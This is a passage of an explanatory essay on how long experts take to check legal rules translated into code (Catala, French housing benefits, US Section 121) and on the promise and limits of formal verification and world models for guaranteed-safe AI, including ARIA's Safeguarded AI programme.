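| A couple of whom only one lived there for long enough | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| A widow, not remarried, who sells 18 months after her husband's death, if the couple qualified for the higher limit just before it | $500,000 | $0 |

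The third row depends on a paragraph that adds up the limits the spouses would have if they weren't married. The fourth depends on another, which applies the couple's conditions as of an earlier date. A reader who stopped after the first limit would get the second and fourth rows wrong.

Writing the code also forces the lawyer to settle points that a reader might pass over. For example, the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. A tenant could live in a house for two years, buy it, rent it to someone else for two years, and still qualify. A regulation counts a year as 365 days, so the code tests for 730 days. The statute leaves other points open. Protzenko told Communications of the ACM that tax law doesn't specify how to round amounts to whole cents. He and Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who teaches Section 121 every year, spent hours debating one fine point of it.

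### Errors in the software and in the law

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the rules for French family benefits, which fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. Their translation is about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text. It agreed with the government's online simulator on the cases they compared, but the simulator left out children in the care of social services. They therefore read the simulator's source code, from an open project called OpenFisca, and found a mistake. In France's overseas territories, the income cap does not apply to families with one child, but the program applied it. The code was public and 365 lines long, but the mistake remained until someone compared the code closely with the law. OpenFisca corrected the mistake after they reported it.

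The law can also contain mistakes. While translating the rules for housing benefits, Merigoux (2022, *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*) found that an executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both errors in July 2022. Before then, software proved to match the order would still have used the wrong amount.

A study of the same benefits, *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, found that officials treat errors in published legal texts as a normal part of the work. The researchers had no access to the official program, so they wrote their own version and interviewed the people who draft the housing law. They concluded that developers make many small choices that nobody notices, such as simplifying a rule or leaving part of it out.

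Some of these choices end up in court. Gules-Guctas, a researcher at Ohio State University, examined 71 US court dockets in which people contested automated decisions about disability, unemployment or food aid. Decisions departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the limits of the system distorted the translation of the statute into code.

Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers could find such errors by reading Catala. They planted a bug in part of the code for Section 121 by reversing a "less than or equal" sign, then showed the code to 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students had 10 minutes to read it and then 15 minutes to ask questions. Seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of those seven had missed the bug. Merigoux and colleagues found the result encouraging given that the students had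 only had a two-hour introduction, and the students also didn't know American tax law. Still, the mistaken certifications are a good reason to have more than one person read the code and to run test cases as well.

### Hours per page of law

About the first 15% of Section 121 took four two-hour sessions. At that rate the whole section would take about 53 hours, though Merigoux and colleagues expect the rest to be easier because the most complicated exceptions come first.

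The housing benefits give a better estimate. Translating the 106 pages of relevant law took 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer, plus 120 hours of legal research and programming. The joint work alone comes to 28 minutes a page. The full 170 hours come to 1.6 hours a page, close to the 1.5 hours assumed earlier for refereeing a mathematical paper. The expert checking time is between 28 minutes and 1.6 hours a page, since it includes the legal research but not the programming.

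*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) puts the length of the French tax code at about 3,500 pages. At the same rates, a code of that length would take between 1,650 and 5,600 hours, or one to three working years. A government could manage that, but the hours grow with the number of pages.

The expert work does not grow with the number of households, because one reading serves all of them, much as one template served all 22 million results of the Equational Theories Project. If a million households claimed housing benefits (an invented figure), 170 hours of work would average about 0.6 seconds each. Somebody may still have to establish the facts of a case, such as whether a house was the owner's main home. An executive at NTT Data, which processes health-insurance claims, told Communications of the ACM that insurers try to settle at least 80%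 of claims automatically, with people handling the rest.

### Amendments and competing readings

Fermat's Last Theorem needs a careful reading only once, but French tax and benefit law changes every year. If a tenth of the 106 pages on housing benefits changed each year, and revising a page took as long as translating it the first time, the revisions would take 17 hours a year and double the total time after ten years. They could take longer, because a new exception can change the effect of a page that nobody amended.

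Even reorganizing a law can require lawyers to read it again. DLA Piper's *Transfer of VAT provisions from the French Tax Code* (2026) explains that France's rules on value-added tax would move to a different code on 1 September 2026, with new numbers, new wording and principles taken from European court decisions. The tax on a given sale may well stay the same, but a lawyer would have to compare the old and new texts to be sure. Any Catala code written beside the old articles would also have to be moved to the new ones.

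Lawyers can also disagree about a text that hasn't changed. Lorenzo and colleagues point out that a programmer writing in Catala must commit to one interpretation. Mathematicians can prove two versions of a conjecture and keep both, but a benefits office has to pay one amount. If a court later rejects the office's reading, the experts must revise the code.

Experiments by Lorenzo and colleagues suggest that AI models could write the code. They collected 591 legal provisions with human translations into Catala and compared the output of several models with these translations. In one example, a rule should apply from 1 January 2023 until the end of September, but the model's version ran until the end of December. This mistake would affect three months of payments but hardly changes the scores, which mainly measure how closely two pieces of code resemble each other. Newer models probably make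 fewer such mistakes, but a lawyer still has to compare the code with the law to find them.

The lawyer therefore reads each article alongside its code, and does so again after an amendment or a relevant court ruling. This takes longer when there are more articles and exceptions.

Another approach uses the existing software as the specification instead of the law. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how researchers reconstructed the language of the French income-tax program and tested their replacement compiler against the tax authority's test cases. This is a good way to modernize old software, but the new version will repeat any misreading of the law in the old one.

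### A proof about a model of the world

Law at least comes with an official text. For a power grid or a self-driving vehicle, experts also have to describe the part of the world in which the system acts. David Dalrymple and his co-authors set out a general method in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system and its surroundings affect each other;
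- a safety specification, a property that the system should have;
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a comparable quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

An invented example shows what such a proof would establish. A vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second. According to the world model, its brakes respond within half a second and then reduce its speed by at least 4 metres per second every second. The specification is that the vehicle must never hit the wall. The distance it needs is at most

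20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

A controller that always brakes at least 60 metres from the wall therefore meets the specification. A proof assistant could check this for every braking strength that the model allows. But on ice, the brakes might reduce the speed by only 1 metre per second every second. The vehicle would need 210 metres to stop and would hit the wall. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only roads on which the brakes work as the model assumes.

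To rely on the result, an expert has to believe that the brakes are at least as strong as the model assumes, that the sensors measure speed and distance accurately, and that the vehicle's computer runs the controller correctly. The specification also has to cover the harms that matter, and this one would permit the vehicle to brake so sharply that the car behind hits it.

Some guarantees are probabilities. If the proof shows that the chance of harm is at most p when the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is q, then

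chance of harm ≤ p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred, and a proof that made p a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. Experts can lower the bound substantially only by gaining better reasons to trust the model.

### Whether anyone can write the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can guarantee safety from most of the dangers people worry about. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to obtain. A vehicle's speed is easy to measure, but nobody can record the state of every cell in a patient's body before giving a drug.

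*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology. The speaker estimates that one group of proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and notes that the function of much human RNA is unknown. He welcomes AI tools for verifying software, but doesn't accept them as a substitute for work on AI safety.

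Defining harm is also difficult. "The treatment does not harm the patient" is not as exact as "the vehicle never touches the wall." A cancer drug may make most patients ill for a month and extend their lives by years. A formal specification needs a rule for weighing the illness against the added years, but doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about that rule, and they can't use a proof assistant to choose it.

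Proponents answer the first objection by limiting the task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly does not require a complete model of the world, because the detail needed depends on the specification and on where people use the system. A model for balancing supply and demand on a power grid can leave out microbiology. This answer is good for equipment that engineers already understand, but much weaker for an AI system that can pursue any goal it is given in any setting, because nobody can tell in advance which parts of the world the model can leave out.

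They also propose conservative bounds, meaning that the model should allow for more than is likely to happen. The engineers in the example could assume that every road is icy, but a vehicle that can see only 60 metres ahead would then have to drive at about 10.5 metres per second instead of 20. The proof can also allow for uncertain starting conditions by covering every speed within the sensor's margin of error. Each conservative assumption restricts what the system may do, and a model that allowed for every conceivable accident would not let the vehicle move.

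Another defence is to monitor whether the model still fits. The vehicle could measure its deceleration each time it brakes lightly and slow to walking pace if the brakes were weaker than expected. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models of their surroundings that people can analyse formally, so that the agents can detect and correct deviations as they work. The paper cites earlier research in which agents learned models with a measurable error.

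A model that usually predicts well may still be unsafe. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions, and that later updates can preserve them. A monitor also has to detect the problem in time. If the vehicle first brakes on ice 60 metres from the wall, the measurement comes too late.

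Steve Omohundro, who supports formal guarantees, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, but disagreed with Dickson's conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he thought past experience was a poor guide, because he expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with much more mathematical ability.

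A speaker in another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, described an experiment in which software extracted an algorithm for addition from a trained neural network, rewrote it in Python, and proved it correct for all numbers. He argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports demanding such bounds, but drug companies get theirs from trials on patients rather than from a complete model of the human body. The addition proof also relied on an exact specification that everyone accepts.

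Dickson's objections are therefore strongest against guarantees for general-purpose AI systems, and much weaker against guarantees for a single well-understood machine.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a programme under Dalrymple to develop these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials among the possible applications.

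The original plan included a large machine-learning project to build AI systems that could do the necessary modelling and proving. ARIA cancelled the second phase of that work shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leadership thought it more likely than not that they would choose no team, because they expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. ARIA instead put more effort into the tools, including the software that people would use to write models and specifications.

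Dalrymple has since handed over leadership, and the programme has moved towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

By May 2026 the programme had produced a revised plan and a set of tools that it still planned to develop into open infrastructure. ARIA said the demonstrations in areas such as energy and clinical trials were still to come. It said it had cancelled the machine-learning work because of progress in AI models, so the cancellation is no evidence that world models are impossible to write. But the eight projects mostly concern computer systems, so their results will provide more evidence about verifying software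 than about modelling the physical world.

In ARIA's earlier plans, AI assistants would also help people write and check the world models and safety specifications, and would give them sample trajectories, which are simulated courses of events, to review. For the vehicle, an expert might look at a few dozen simulated journeys and notice that none of them includes ice. This is a useful test of a model, much like the Liquid Tensor team's examples for its definitions, but the simulations come from the model itself and can't show what it leaves out. For that, the expert needs measurements from real roads.

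The expert therefore has to read the world model, the specification and the evidence that both fit the real situation. The expert would have to check them again if the brakes or the route changed, or if the monitor raised an alarm. A harder task usually requires a longer model. A model of an empty warehouse might cover only the floor, the walls and the brakes, while a model of a public road would also have to cover weather, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and the expert would have to judge the assumptions about each.

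### Essays and strategy advice

Nobody has offered a useful specification for an essay or a piece of strategy advice. A client could require an essay to have 2,000 words, correct spelling and genuine quotations, but a misleading essay can meet all three conditions. Advice to enter a new market is just as hard to specify, because the company may not know for years how the decision turned out, and good advice can still lose money through bad luck. Software can check the quotations and the arithmetic, but an expert still has to read the rest and judge whether the argument holds, so a 40-page report takes about twice as long to check as a 20-page one.
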